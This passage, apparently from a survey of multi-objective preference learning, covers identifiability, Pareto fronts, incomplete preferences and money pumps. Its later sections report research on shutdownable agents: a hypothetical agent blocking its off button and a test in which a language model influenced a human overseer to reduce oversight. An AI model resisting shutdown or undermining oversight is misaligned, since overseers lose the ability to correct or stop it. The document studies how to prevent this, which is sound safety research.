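Other comparison models have a similar problem with scale. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model avoids it by fixing the amount of noise in the labels in advance. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a model that learns both an average reward and a level of uncertainty for each answer from a language model. Multiplying all the averages and standard deviations by the same number leaves every preference probability unchanged. To solve this, the paper adds two thresholds, called anchors, and information about whether individual answers exceed them. In a simulation, the version with two anchors recovered both quantities, while methods that used only preferences did not. Anchors for separate objectives might fix the scale in the MOBT model too, but the labeller would then have to do more than compare whole trips.

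### Swapped and rotated objectives

With two objectives, the labels leave only two things open: the scale, and which objective is speed and which is safety. A designer who knows that A is faster and B is safer can easily settle the second from the learned scores for that pair.

With three objectives, subtracting the average of δ's entries from each entry leaves three numbers that add up to zero, so they describe an arrow in a plane. The labels determine the arrow's length but not its direction. Labels on many pairs also determine the angles between their arrows, but rotating all the arrows by any shared angle, or reflecting them all in a mirror, doesn't change any label probability. Infinitely many sets of objectives therefore fit the labels equally well, even if the learner knows γ exactly.

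Add comfort to speed and safety, and consider the matrix

U = (2/3)11ᵀ − I,

where 1 is a column of three ones and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying a vector by U replaces each entry with two thirds of the total minus that entry, which turns the arrow by 180 degrees.

Suppose the first trip in a pair is four points faster, equally safe and one point less comfortable, so δ is (4, 0, −1). The matrix turns δ into (−2, 2, 3). Both vectors have a sum of 3 and a spread of 3.74. With γ = 0.5, α = 1 and β = 0, both vectors give the labels ≻, ≺, ≈ and ∥ probabilities of 0.322, 0.016, 0.195 and 0.467.

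The learner could settle on the second version as easily as the first. Its first objective would then be

−(1/3) × speed + (2/3) × safety + (2/3) × comfort.

A designer who mistook this for speed would train the agent to drive more slowly. The rotation can also make two trips appear to involve a conflict between objectives when they don't. A trip that is three points faster and otherwise identical has δ = (3, 0, 0), so it dominates the other trip. After the rotation, δ is (−1, 2, 2), so the faster trip appears worse on one objective and better on two.

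Rotations by smaller angles also mix the objectives. The table gives the true weights in the first learned objective when the arrows rotate in one direction.

| Rotation | Speed | Safety | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 30° | 0.91 | 0.33 | −0.24 |
| 60° | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| 90° | 0.33 | 0.91 | −0.24 |
| 120° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 180° | −0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

At 120 degrees, the first learned objective is simply safety, and the other two have also changed places. Six of the possible rotations and reflections only rename the objectives, including one that leaves the names as they are. All the others mix the objectives in ways that renaming can't undo.

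A designer might recognise a mixture from how the learned objectives depend on the features. If speed should depend only on the minutes taken, a learned "speed" that rises with gentle braking is suspicious. But this check uses knowledge that didn't come from the labels, and it's harder to apply when the features are the internal states of a neural network.

Pairwise comparisons have a related limit outside the MOBT model. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) considers rewards that vary randomly and may be correlated across options, and shows that infinitely many correlation patterns give the same pairwise probabilities.

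### The Pareto front

The value of learning the objectives depends on which policies the designer can find with them. A policy may produce different trips on different days, so its utility vector is the average of those trips' utility vectors. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) defines the Pareto front as the set of policies that no other policy dominates. If the only available policies produce trips A, B and C, the front consists of the policies for A and B, because A dominates C.

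The usual way to find policies on the front is scalarisation, which combines the objectives into a single score. In linear scalarisation, the designer chooses non-negative weights that add up to one, such as 0.7 for speed and 0.3 for safety, and trains the agent to maximise the weighted sum. Repeating this with different weights gives a range of policies. If all the weights are positive, the best policy is on the front, since any policy that dominated it would have a higher score. If a weight is zero, the best policy may not be on the front, because an agent trained only for speed could learn the less safe of two equally fast policies.

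Linear scalarisation can miss parts of the front. Suppose a third policy, F, has the vector (3, 1.5). It is safer than A and faster than B, so neither dominates it. But A scores higher than F whenever the weight on speed is above 1/3, and B scores higher than F whenever it is below 0.6, so at least one of them beats F at every possible weight. According to the 2014 survey, this limitation is general, because linear weights reach only the convex hull, which can be smaller than the front.

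The gap closes if the agent can randomise. Tossing a coin between A and B gives an average of (3, 2), which dominates F. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) states more generally that when policies may be random, trying all the linear weights finds every weakly Pareto optimal policy, meaning every policy that no other policy beats on all objectives. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that when problems measure long-run average costs, the achievable results form a convex shape with flat sides. The front lies on the boundary of this shape, and each corner corresponds to a policy that doesn't randomise.

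However, the coin toss is better than F only on average. On any given day, the passenger gets either the risky trip or the slow one. Someone who wants a moderate trip every time might reasonably prefer F, and averages of utility vectors don't capture that preference.

### Which guarantees survive

Drago and colleagues use linear scalarisation and ask what happens when the designer applies the weights to the learned objectives instead of the true ones. The answer comes from tracking the weights. If w is the list of weights on the learned objectives and e is the list of equal weights, the agent in effect maximises the true objectives with weights

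e + cUᵀ(w − e),

where U now stands for whichever rotation, reflection or swap the learner has ended up with. The formula starts from equal weights, turns the designer's departure from them in some unknown direction, and shrinks it by c.

If the designer chooses equal weights, w − e is zero and the errors have no effect. The best policies under the learned objectives are exactly the best policies under the true ones, for any number of objectives. This guarantee is useful, but a single reward could also represent the equally weighted sum, and the reason to learn several objectives is to be able to weight them unequally.

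If the distance between the designer's weights w and equal weights e is less than 1/√(d(d − 1)), where d is the number of objectives, the true weights all stay positive, so the resulting policy is still on the true Pareto front. For three objectives the limit is 0.41, so the designer can put a weight of 0.6 on one objective, but not 0.7, and stay within the limit when splitting the remaining weight evenly.

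The region where this guarantee holds shrinks quickly as objectives are added.

| Objectives | Distance limit | Share of all possible weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.41 | 60% |
| 4 | 0.29 | 30% |
| 5 | 0.22 | 13% |

A policy on the front may not have the emphasis the designer wanted. Suppose the learned objectives are rotated by 180 degrees, and the designer chooses weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 to put extra emphasis on speed. The true weights are then 0.17, 0.42 and 0.42. No policy dominates the result, but speed counts for less than either of the other objectives. Raising the chosen weight on "speed" would lower its true weight, and lowering it would do the opposite.

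With two objectives, linearly scalarising the learned objectives yields only policies that linearly scalarising the true objectives could also yield. If c is 1, the two sets of policies are identical. If c is less than 1, policies at the extremes may be missing from the learned set, as trip E was.

With three objectives, weights outside the safe region can lead to a policy that another policy beats on every objective. Drago and colleagues limit how bad this can be. Let B be the largest range of any objective, meaning the difference between its best and worst values over all policies. If c is 1, no other policy can be better by more than B/4 on all three objectives at once. If c is between 0.5 and 1, the limit is

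(2c − 1)B / (2(1 + c)),

which is about 0.14B when c is 0.75 and zero when c is 0.5. For smaller c it stays at zero. Assuming too large a γ therefore offers some protection against rotation, because it keeps the true weights near equal. The price is again that the designer can reach less of the front.

Drago and colleagues also show that the limit can't be improved, using a choice between just two actions. In terms of trips, suppose the second trip is better than the first by 4 points of speed, 0.9 points of safety and 0.9 points of comfort. The largest range, B, is 4, so B/4 is 1. If the learned objectives have turned by 180 degrees and the designer puts all the weight on the first one, the second trip's advantage is

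−(1/3) × 4 + (2/3) × 0.9 + (2/3) × 0.9 = −0.13.

The agent picks the first trip, although the second is better in every way. If the gains in safety and comfort had been 1.1 points instead of 0.9, the advantage would have been +0.13 and the agent would have picked the second trip.

The guarantee of "a loss of at most a quarter" applies only to the smallest of the three losses, which is 0.9 in this example. The agent still loses all 4 points of speed, the entire range of that objective. An agent can therefore meet the guarantee and still do as badly as possible on the objective that the designer cares about most.

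These results assume that the learner has found the labeller's exact label probabilities, and estimation error adds to the possible losses.

### More than three objectives

With four or more objectives, the guarantees for equal weights and for the shrinking region around them still hold, but the theorem sets no limit on the loss outside that region. The proof for three objectives relies on at most one of the true weights being negative, whereas with four objectives two can be. For example, a learned objective could have true weights of −0.18, −0.18, 0.68 and 0.68, so an agent maximising it would work against two of the labeller's objectives.

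Two labels are enough to identify a single utility up to a constant, and four labels identify more, but Drago and colleagues describe their guarantees as vacuous beyond three objectives. They conjecture that this is because no four-label model, whatever its formula, can separate an arbitrary number of objectives. They haven't proved this, and a formula that used more than the sum and the spread might do better.

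The MOBT formula has a separate problem with many objectives. The spread measures how much the entries of δ differ in size, even if none of them is negative. With five objectives, a trip that is better than another on one and equal on the other four gives a large spread but no conflict. For ≻ to be more likely than ∥ for such a pair, γ has to be below 0.56. But for ∥ to be the most likely label when one objective strongly opposes the other four, γ has to be above 0.84. Some values of γ satisfy both conditions with two or three objectives, but none does with four or more.

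### Two and three objectives on a grid

To illustrate the theory, Drago and colleagues used the five-by-five grid from Bianconi's thesis with smaller penalties. The row objective falls by 0.1 for each row below the top, and the penalty for a cell next to an obstacle is 0.5. The target objective is unchanged, and each trajectory has 20 steps. The version with two objectives has no obstacles.

Each of ten runs used 2,000 trajectories from a policy that explored the grid without regard to the rewards, and a simulated labeller compared 5,000 random pairs. The labeller followed the MOBT model with γ = 0.5. The learner was given this value, which made c equal to 1 and removed the scale problem, so any remaining mixing would have to come from rotation or a poor fit.

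With two objectives, the average of the ten learned rewards matched the target objective almost exactly. It was high in the target cell and nearly constant elsewhere. The learned row objective fell from the top row to the bottom as it should, apart from a constant shift, which is harmless because every trajectory has the same number of steps.

With three objectives, the learned rewards were partly mixed together. Part of the obstacle penalty appeared in the learned target and row objectives, and the learned row objective also gave a positive reward in the target cell, where the true row objective gives its lowest value. The sizes of the rewards were roughly right. An agent that maximised the learned row objective might head for the target, and a designer could not tell from the labels that anything was wrong.

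The theorem predicts this leakage, but the experiment doesn't prove that rotation caused it. The researchers fitted the rewards with Adam, the optimiser that gave poorer fits in Bianconi's tests, and they note that it may not reach a local minimum. They also averaged the rewards over ten runs. If each run ended with a different rotation, averaging would mix the rewards further. Searching for the rotation that brings each run's learned rewards closest to the true ones would test this directly. If applying those rotations removed the leakage, rotation would be the explanation.

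The researchers also matched the learned objectives to the true ones before averaging, which they could do only because they knew the true rewards. With real people, a designer would have to work out which objective was which from the learned rewards alone.

Knowing γ also helped. With two objectives, an agent that goes straight to the target and stays there scores 16.7 on the target objective and −8.0 on the row objective. One that goes straight to the top row scores −2.0 and −0.6. Going to the top row has the higher weighted score only if the target's weight is below about 0.28. If the labeller's γ had been 0.2 while the learner assumed 0.5, c would have been 0.4 and the target's true weight could not have fallen below 0.3. No choice of weights would then have sent the agent to the top row, even though that is the best policy for the row objective.

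An earlier version of the paper by Drago and colleagues also tested policies computed from the learned rewards. The task was a simple control problem with two objectives, bringing a number close to zero and keeping the actions small, and a formula gives its true front. The researchers measured the policies by hypervolume, the size of the region of outcomes that a set of policies dominates. The policies covered 0.86 of the true front's hypervolume with 1,000 comparisons and 0.96 with 5,000, but the margins of error were 0.28 and 0.21, so the improvement could be due to chance. The simulated labeller and the learner again had the same conflict sensitivity, and with two objectives the later theorem guarantees that the whole front is recoverable in that case. We can therefore infer little from the result about how the method would do with three objectives or with a labeller whose γ is unknown.

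## How should an agent choose between options it cannot rank?

A labeller can mark a pair of options "incomparable" and move on, but a self-driving car with a passenger still has to choose one way to drive. Bales, Cohen and Handfield point out in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that standard decision theory gives no advice to agents with gaps in their rankings, because it treats such agents as irrational.

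The most permissive rule is maximality, which Amartya Sen defended. It lets an agent choose any option that no other available option beats. Sen distinguished maximal options from optimal ones, which are at least as good as every alternative. Among trips A, B and C, none is optimal, because neither A nor B is at least as good as the other, and C is worse than A. But A and B are both maximal, so the car may take either. It may not take C, since A is faster and no riskier.

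Maximality rules out an option only when another available option is better. A reckless 10-minute trip with vector (6, 0) is also maximal if no safer trip is as fast, so an agent that follows only this rule could drive recklessly every day.

A designer can instead leave the choice to the user, who either picks a policy from the Pareto front or sets weights on the objectives. Picking a policy is safer when the objectives are learned from labels, because a learned "speed" objective may be a mixture of several things. Policies can be described by their outcomes, and a choice such as "twenty minutes with hard braking, or thirty without" is easy to understand. A user who can't rank the two will choose arbitrarily, but this affects only one journey as long as nobody uses the choice to infer how much extra time the user would accept to avoid hard braking.

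Another possibility is a fixed default. The car drives B unless some other trip dominates it. Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, argues that agents with incomplete preferences can protect themselves from harm by keeping the status quo until a clear improvement comes along. If the default is cautious, the car never drives less safely than the default. However, the outcome then depends heavily on the starting point. If one car starts with A and another with B, neither ever switches to the other's trip, even if both have the same objectives. People have similar habits, such as valuing a thing more once they own it. Psychologists usually count these as anomalies, but *Choices without preferences* explains several of them as rational behaviour under incomplete preferences.

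The car can also alternate between A and B or toss a coin, which treats the two trips evenly.

### A moderate average without a moderate trip

If the car alternates between fast and slow trips, its average vector is (3, 2), but no single trip is moderate. A passenger whose train leaves 27 minutes after the car sets off catches it on the fast days and misses it on the slow ones. With a steady 25-minute trip and a safety score of 2, the average is the same and the passenger catches the train every day.

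Average utility vectors don't show this difference, so a designer who wants every trip to be moderate has to add that requirement, for example by including an objective for arriving within 27 minutes or by allowing only policies that don't mix.

Chance in the world causes a different problem. Suppose two roads lead to the station. Tonight one will produce trip A and the other trip B, and the car has no idea which. Road 2 also shortens whichever trip it produces by one minute. If road 1 produces A, road 2 produces B+, a 29-minute version of B. If road 1 produces B, road 2 produces A+, a 19-minute version of A. The two results are incomparable either way, so a principle called Statewise Maximality permits the car to have no preference for road 2.

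But road 1 gives an even chance of A or B, while road 2 gives an even chance of A+ or B+. Since A+ is strictly better than A and B+ is strictly better than B, a rival principle, Stochastic Dominance, requires the car to prefer road 2. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* defends this principle in cases like this one. Average utility vectors also favor road 2, since road 1 averages (3, 2) and road 2 averages (3.2, 2).

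### The money pump

Suppose the car plans to drive A+. Someone offers B in exchange, and the car accepts because neither trip is better. Then someone offers A for B, and the car accepts for the same reason. It has now traded a 19-minute trip for an equally risky 20-minute one. Maximality permits each swap, but together they leave the car worse off by its own standards.

Philosophers call such a sequence a money pump, because a trader could charge for each swap. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson uses pumps to argue that rationality requires complete preferences. Gustafsson concedes that the simple version is a poor way to exploit anyone, because the car could decline either swap. A trader who hoped for a profit might end up only exchanging B for A+.

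The car can also easily avoid the simple pump by taking precautions. Swapping A+ for B might lead to A, which is worse than A+, and can't lead to anything better than A+, so the car should refuse B. Gustafsson argues that rationality requires this precaution, and then constructs a longer pump that exploits it. In the version below, A− is a 21-minute version of A and B− is a 31-minute version of B. The car holds A+ and knows the whole sequence in advance.

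| Offer | If the car accepts | If the car declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (20 minutes) | offer 2 |
| 2 | A− (21 minutes) | offer 3 |
| 3 | B (30 minutes) | offer 4 |
| 4 | B− (31 minutes) | keeps A+ (19 minutes) |

The car reasons backwards from the end:

1. At offer 4, neither A+ nor B− is better, so it might take either.
2. At offer 3, declining might end in B−, which is worse than B, and can't end in anything better than B. Precaution tells the car to accept B.
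3. At offer 2, the choice is therefore between A− and B, and the car might take either.
4. At offer 1, declining might end in A−, which is worse than A, and can't end in anything better than A. Precaution tells the car to accept A.

So the car takes the 20-minute trip, although it could have kept the 19-minute one by declining four times.

Gustafsson rules out simply declining all four offers by assuming that the rational choice at any point depends only on the options still ahead. At offer 4, the B that the car turned down no longer matters, so nothing makes it irrational to accept B−. Gustafsson also assumes that the rationality of a choice doesn't depend on what the agent will in fact do later, so a car that is certain it will decline B− must still take precautions against accepting it. Gustafsson acknowledges that the argument fails if an agent's plans can bind its later choices.

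### Rules that remember

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at MIT, bases a reply on this point in the forum post *there are no coherence theorems*. The agent follows one extra policy, which is never to choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. In the simple pump, a car that has given up A+ for B then refuses A. In the longer pump, the car declines A− if it has declined A, and B− if it has declined B. If the car declines the first offer, it can then end up only with B or A+. Neither is worse than A, and A+ is better, so the car has no reason to accept A.

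An agent that follows the policy never acts against its preferences if they are transitive and it can foresee its offers. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Z and Y, where Y is worse than X. Under the policy, it takes Z. This would go against its preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and the agent would have kept X because it foresaw that both later options were worse.

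Thornley also disputes a broader claim, often repeated by writers on AI safety, that "coherence theorems" prove an agent will choose dominated strategies unless it acts as if it maximised expected utility. Thornley checked the theorems cited for this claim. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives the axioms, including completeness, that an agent's preferences must satisfy to fit expected utility, but it doesn't cover losses. Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but they constrain only beliefs. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes completeness. Money-pump arguments support the claim only with further assumptions, such as Gustafsson's. Thornley is right about what the theorems state, though this doesn't show that advanced agents will keep incomplete preferences.

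Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turns the idea into a formal rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable now, discards any plan that was beaten earlier by another of them, and may pick any that remain. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never ends up with a dominated plan if it knows which choices may lie ahead, and extends the result to choices that involve chance. Ordinary maximality doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid dominated plans, even if it reasons backwards.

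The table shows what can happen under different rules when a car with A+ can swap it for B and then swap B for A.

| Rule | Possible results |
|---|---|
| Maximality without memory | A+, B or A |
| A coin toss at each offer | A+ half the time, B a quarter, A a quarter |
| Keep the current trip unless another dominates it | A+ |
| Maximality with memory | A+ or B |
| Fixed positive weights on speed and safety | A+ or B, depending on the weights |

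An agent that relies on memory makes choices that depend on its past. If two cars both hold B and are offered A, the one that gave up A+ must refuse, while one that started with B may accept, even though they have the same options and objectives. Gustafsson regards this dependence on the past as irrational. Thornley answers that a designer needs to know only whether an agent can make a plan and stick to it, which it clearly can. That seems right for engineering purposes, but the agent does need a reliable record. If the car's log resets every night, it could trade A+ for B on Monday and B for A on Tuesday, ending up with a worse option than it started with.

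### Do the gaps survive?

An agent that protects itself with plans and policies might end up behaving as if it had a complete ranking. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that agents with incomplete preferences have an incentive to complete them.

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, the two share a pizza, and each can veto a change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but anchovy is Lorell's favorite of the three and Wentworth's least favorite. Wentworth would veto a switch from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell would veto a switch from anchovy to pepperoni. So they can never go from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both would gain. They can fix this with a contract in which each gives up one veto with some probability. They choose the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before, and the only net change is that some mushroom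 pizzas become pepperoni.

Speed and safety can take the place of the two friends. Suppose a car plans 120 journeys, starting with trip C on 30 of them and trip B on 90. Before each journey it is offered one trip, equally likely to be A, B or C. Without the contract, it switches only if the new trip dominates the old one. Under the contract, it always ignores the loss of speed in moving from C to B, and with probability one third it ignores the loss of safety in moving from B to A.

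| Final trip | With both vetoes | With the contract (average) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 |
| B | 90 | 90 |
| C | 20 | 10 |

The contract turns ten C trips into A trips, which are faster and equally safe, and leaves the number of B trips unchanged. A single utility function can represent the resulting preferences, whichever way the random draw goes. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents able to bind themselves will complete their preferences, so incompleteness is not a stable basis for safety.

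They present the argument as an intuitive sketch and list its weak points. It requires the two sides to agree about which offers are likely, and to plan ahead when signing the contract but not when trading. It also starts from an agent that refuses every swap between incomparable trips. The argument is a good objection to the fixed default, which loses opportunities by refusing such swaps. But a car that follows maximality could accept B in place of C without any contract.

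Under maximality with memory, a car can commit to one undominated policy at the start. If policies can be random, every such policy is optimal for some set of weights, so the car will act like one that has those weights. An observer who watched only that car couldn't tell which kind it was.

Wentworth raised a similar objection in the comments on Petersen's article: the rule seems to complete the agent's preferences entirely at the first step. Petersen replied that picking a plan is different from preferring it. A mule that can't rank hay against water may walk to the hay, and we can then predict where it will end up, but it might choose the water next time. Wentworth answered that the agent's behaviour after the first step is what matters for shutdown, because an agent might arbitrarily pick a plan in which nobody presses the off button and then defend that plan. Petersen agreed that having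 several acceptable plans isn't enough to make an agent safe to shut down, and pointed to the further conditions in Thornley's proposal. The exchange did not settle whether the gap would show in a capable agent's behaviour.

Even on Petersen's account, unforeseen offers can make an agent treat some incomparable options as ranked. A car that gave up A+ for B and is then unexpectedly offered A has to refuse it, as if it preferred B to A. Petersen proves a limit on this effect when options fall into classes and two options are comparable exactly when they belong to the same class. However many choices the agent faces, it remains free to choose among the best options of the different classes.

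Trips judged by dominance don't form such classes. A and B are incomparable, but a 35-minute trip with vector (1, 1) is comparable with both because it is worse than both. A narrower result still applies to the car. Its choice stays open among trips that are mutually incomparable and that no other trip dominates. Thornley's shutdown proposal does have the class structure that the limit requires.

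### Incomplete preferences for shutdown

Thornley wants to use gaps in an agent's preferences to stop it from resisting shutdown. Most goals are easier to achieve if the agent keeps running, so an agent with almost any goal may have a reason to protect itself. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates the conditions of Thornley's 2024 theorem, which include transitive preferences, backward induction, and indifference to whether anyone has tampered with the shutdown button, except for the results of the tampering. Under these conditions, the agent acts on its overall preferences between outcomes, and many agents will believe that they can do more good by staying on.

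If preferences are complete, making the agent indifferent about shutdown hardly helps. An agent that is exactly indifferent between a short run and a long one gains a reason to resist shutdown as soon as the long run gets slightly better, and a reason to seek shutdown as soon as the short run does. A preferential gap doesn't have this weakness, because a small improvement to one option needn't create a preference.

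Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, therefore proposes agents with Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. Such an agent has preferences between many pairs of runs that end at the same time, but none between runs that end at different times. No improvement to a longer run makes the agent prefer it to a shorter one. This is stricter than dominance, under which the car switches from B to any trip that is both faster and safer. Here, lacking a preference between two runs means that the agent chooses between them at random.

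In the real world, actions change the odds of shutdown instead of fixing its time. Thornley shows that POST, together with some other conditions, implies a rule called Neutrality+. If options X and Y can lead to the same set L of run lengths, the agent chooses X over Y whenever

Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l),

where the sums run over every length l in L, and u(X | l) is the expected utility of X if the run has length l. The probabilities of the different lengths don't appear.

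Suppose an agent cares only about making paperclips. It makes 10 if it runs for a day and 100 if it runs for a week, and both are equally likely. Blocking the off button would use up one paperclip and raise the chance of a full week to 90%. An ordinary maximiser expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 55 paperclips if it leaves the button alone and 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 99 = 90 if it blocks it, so it blocks it. Under Neutrality+, leaving the button alone scores 10 + 100 = 110 and blocking it scores 9 + 99 = 108, so the agent leaves it alone. The rule works here even though the agent's goal is useless to people, and Thornley intends it as a backstop for cases where training has produced the wrong goals. But if blocking the button did not use up a paperclip, both options would score 110 and the formula would not decide between them, so the protection depends on resistance requiring some sacrifice.

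Training such an agent takes an unusual reward, because ordinary training tends to produce an agent that always makes the same choice. After a first test on simple agents in a single grid, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tried the method on neural networks and a language model. An agent moves around a small grid collecting coins before it shuts down, and it can press a button that delays the shutdown. It plays the same grid 32 times without being able to remember earlier rounds. In round i, a coin of value c earns

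λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a constant below 1, a counts how often the agent has already chosen this run length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most that the agent could collect in a run of this length. Take λ = 0.9 and two lengths. An agent that chose the long run in rounds 1 and 2 has its reward in round 3 multiplied by 0.9 for another long run and by 1.11 for a short one. Since it can't remember what it chose, the best it can do is to pick a length at random each time and then collect as many coins as possible.

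Cullen and colleagues trained agents on 976 grids, including rotated and reflected copies, and tested them on 200 grids based on new designs. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on 400 multiple-choice descriptions of similar situations and tested it on 1,000 more. Usefulness is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the run length it chose. Neutrality is the entropy of its choice of run length. With two lengths, neutrality is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time. PPO and A2C are standard training algorithms.

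| Agent | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, new reward | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.667 | 0.742 | 0.000 | 0.747 |
| A2C | 0.635 | 0.742 | 0.000 | 0.769 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.966 |

The new reward made the grid agents more useful on unfamiliar grids, although agents with the ordinary reward did better on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choice kept the agents from overfitting. A neutrality of 0.75 is still far from an even split. An agent that behaved the same way on every grid would score 0.75 if it chose one length about 79% of the time.

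With the ordinary reward, the language model always pressed the button and took the larger coin. With the new one, it took the best short run 564 times and the best long run 436 times. The choice stayed close to even although the coin values varied from prompt to prompt, which suggests a gap rather than exact indifference. But the test prompts closely resembled the training prompts, with larger coin values, so the results provide little evidence of how far the behaviour generalises.

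A separate test of 100 prompts was closer to the actual worry. The model could either influence a human overseer, which offered more reward overall but reduced oversight, or choose an option that kept oversight and earned more for a given run length. The model with ordinary training influenced the overseer in 91% of cases, and the model with the new training did so in 47%. This is a large drop, but an agent that satisfied Neutrality+ would choose the second option every time. Since 47% is close to chance, the model may have learned to choose at random between the two options without learning to ignore the odds of shutdown. Cullen and colleagues leave a proper test of Neutrality+, larger agents and more realistic tasks to future work.

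### Separate objectives and hard choices

POST stops an agent from trading off the length of the run against everything else. A broader argument for agents with several objectives rests on a similar idea. If speed and safety are weighted equally, the reckless 10-minute trip scores 6 in total while A and B each score 5, so an agent that maximizes the total has to drive recklessly. An agent that keeps speed and safety separate doesn't have to, and a default of B would rule out the reckless trip. Separate objectives let a designer set a limit, but maximality alone doesn't set one.

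*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) goes further and treats incomplete preferences as a requirement for safety. It models shutdown as a game in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences and every act includes an instruction to shut down or carry on. One condition is that preferences about the task and preferences about shutdown must be independent of each other.

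In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) doubts that agents built as optimisers can handle incommensurable options. Wang's first objection, the Identification Problem, is that agents relying on multi-objective optimisation can't recognise when options are incommensurable. The Pareto front indeed doesn't identify such cases, because two trips can both be on the front without posing a hard choice for a labeller who accepts a little less safety for much more speed.

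A model trained on four-way labels can estimate how likely a person is to call two trips incomparable, and the agent could ask the passenger whenever that probability is high. This only partly solves the problem. Wang argues that keeping a human in the loop is insufficient in many settings, and driving is one example, because a car that has to brake or swerve can't wait for a reply. The designer has to choose a default for such cases beforehand.

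Wang's second objection, the Resolution Problem, is that even agents that could recognise hard choices could only pick arbitrarily, because they lack the autonomy to resolve them by changing their own objectives. This may matter little for a car, since a passenger can more easily accept a coin toss between two undominated trips than a car that changes how much weight it gives to safety. Wang also warns that giving machines this autonomy involves trade-offs that are hard to see. One of them concerns shutdown, because an agent that could settle hard choices by rewriting its objectives could also give itself a preference between short and long runs, which Thornley's proposal requires it to leave unranked.

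## Would it work better to ask about each objective separately?

A labeller who marks trips A and B "incomparable" has probably noticed that A is faster and B is safer, but the label doesn't record which trip is better on which objective. A more detailed question would record this. The table compares the four-way question with four alternatives.

| Question to the labeller | Possible answer for A and B | What the designer must supply |
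|---|---|---|
| Which trip is better, or are they equal or incomparable? | incomparable | a list of objectives |
| Which trip is faster? Which is safer? | A is faster, B is safer | a list of objectives |
| Which trip is better if speed counts 0.7 and safety 0.3? | A | a list of objectives, and weights for each question |
| Which way of driving do you prefer, or can't you tell? | B's | a way to measure each objective |
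| Which trip do you prefer? | B | a way to measure each objective |

### One answer per objective

Asking about speed and safety separately gives the learner two sets of ordinary two-way labels, and the learner can fit a Bradley–Terry model to each. If utilities are weighted sums of features, both losses are convex, so the search can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, as it can with four-way labels.

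The answers also show which objective is which, because each question names one. With three objectives, a rotation can turn the utility difference (4, 0, −1) into (−2, 2, 3) without changing the probability of any four-way label. Asking about speed alone would distinguish the two, because the labeller would call the first trip faster 98% of the time with the original difference and 12% with the rotated one.

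If a labeller judges by dominance, you can work out the four-way label from their separate answers, but not the other way round. With three objectives, and the option to call two trips equal on any of them, there are 27 possible patterns of answers, and 12 of them get the label ∥.

Separate answers leave out which trade-offs a labeller would accept, which an overall label can show. For example, a labeller who accepts a little less safety for a lot more speed may prefer a 15-minute trip with a safety score of 2 to B, but be unable to rank A against B. The separate answers are the same for both pairs, so only an overall question reveals this difference. Per-objective labels are therefore enough to find the Pareto front, but not to choose a point on it.

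Safe RLHF (Josef Dai and colleagues, 2024) is an early example from language-model training. According to *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026), the method learns a reward model and a separate cost model from human feedback, then trains the language model to earn reward while limiting cost. It needs comparisons on both reward and cost, and Gong and colleagues note that cost comparisons are often scarce and expensive to collect.

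Their own method, PreSa, asks which of two stretches of behaviour is better and whether each one is safe. The second question adds information because knowing that B is safer than A doesn't tell the learner whether A is safe enough. If the labeller marks A as unsafe and B as safe, the car should drive like B, and nobody has to say how many minutes a hard stop is worth. The labeller still has to decide what counts as safe, and people may disagree about that. In driving tests with real human feedback, PreSa completed more of the task and behaved safely more often than a version of Safe RLHF and methods that used only preferences.

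### Comparisons under stated weights

Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, tell the labeller how much each objective counts and then ask for a comparison. If speed counts 0.7 and safety 0.3, trip A scores 3.1 and trip B scores 2.3, so the labeller picks A with probability 0.69. If the weights are swapped, that probability falls to 0.31. These two probabilities imply that

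0.7δ₁ + 0.3δ₂ = 0.8

0.3δ₁ + 0.7δ₂ = −0.8

The only solution is δ₁ = 2 and δ₂ = −2, so the learner recovers both differences and can match each one to its objective. In practice, the learner fits one model of the whole reward vector to labels given under many weightings.

Stated weights cannot represent incomparability, because they rank any two trips. The label can take a middle value, but Mu and colleagues use that value both for equal trips and for unclear judgements.

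They prove that a perfectly consistent labeller who can answer under any weights provides enough information to find the whole Pareto front if the front is convex. For a front of any shape, it is enough to ask about each objective separately, which means putting all the weight on one objective at a time. For instance, no weighted sum selects trip F over both A and B, but separate questions show that neither A nor B dominates F.

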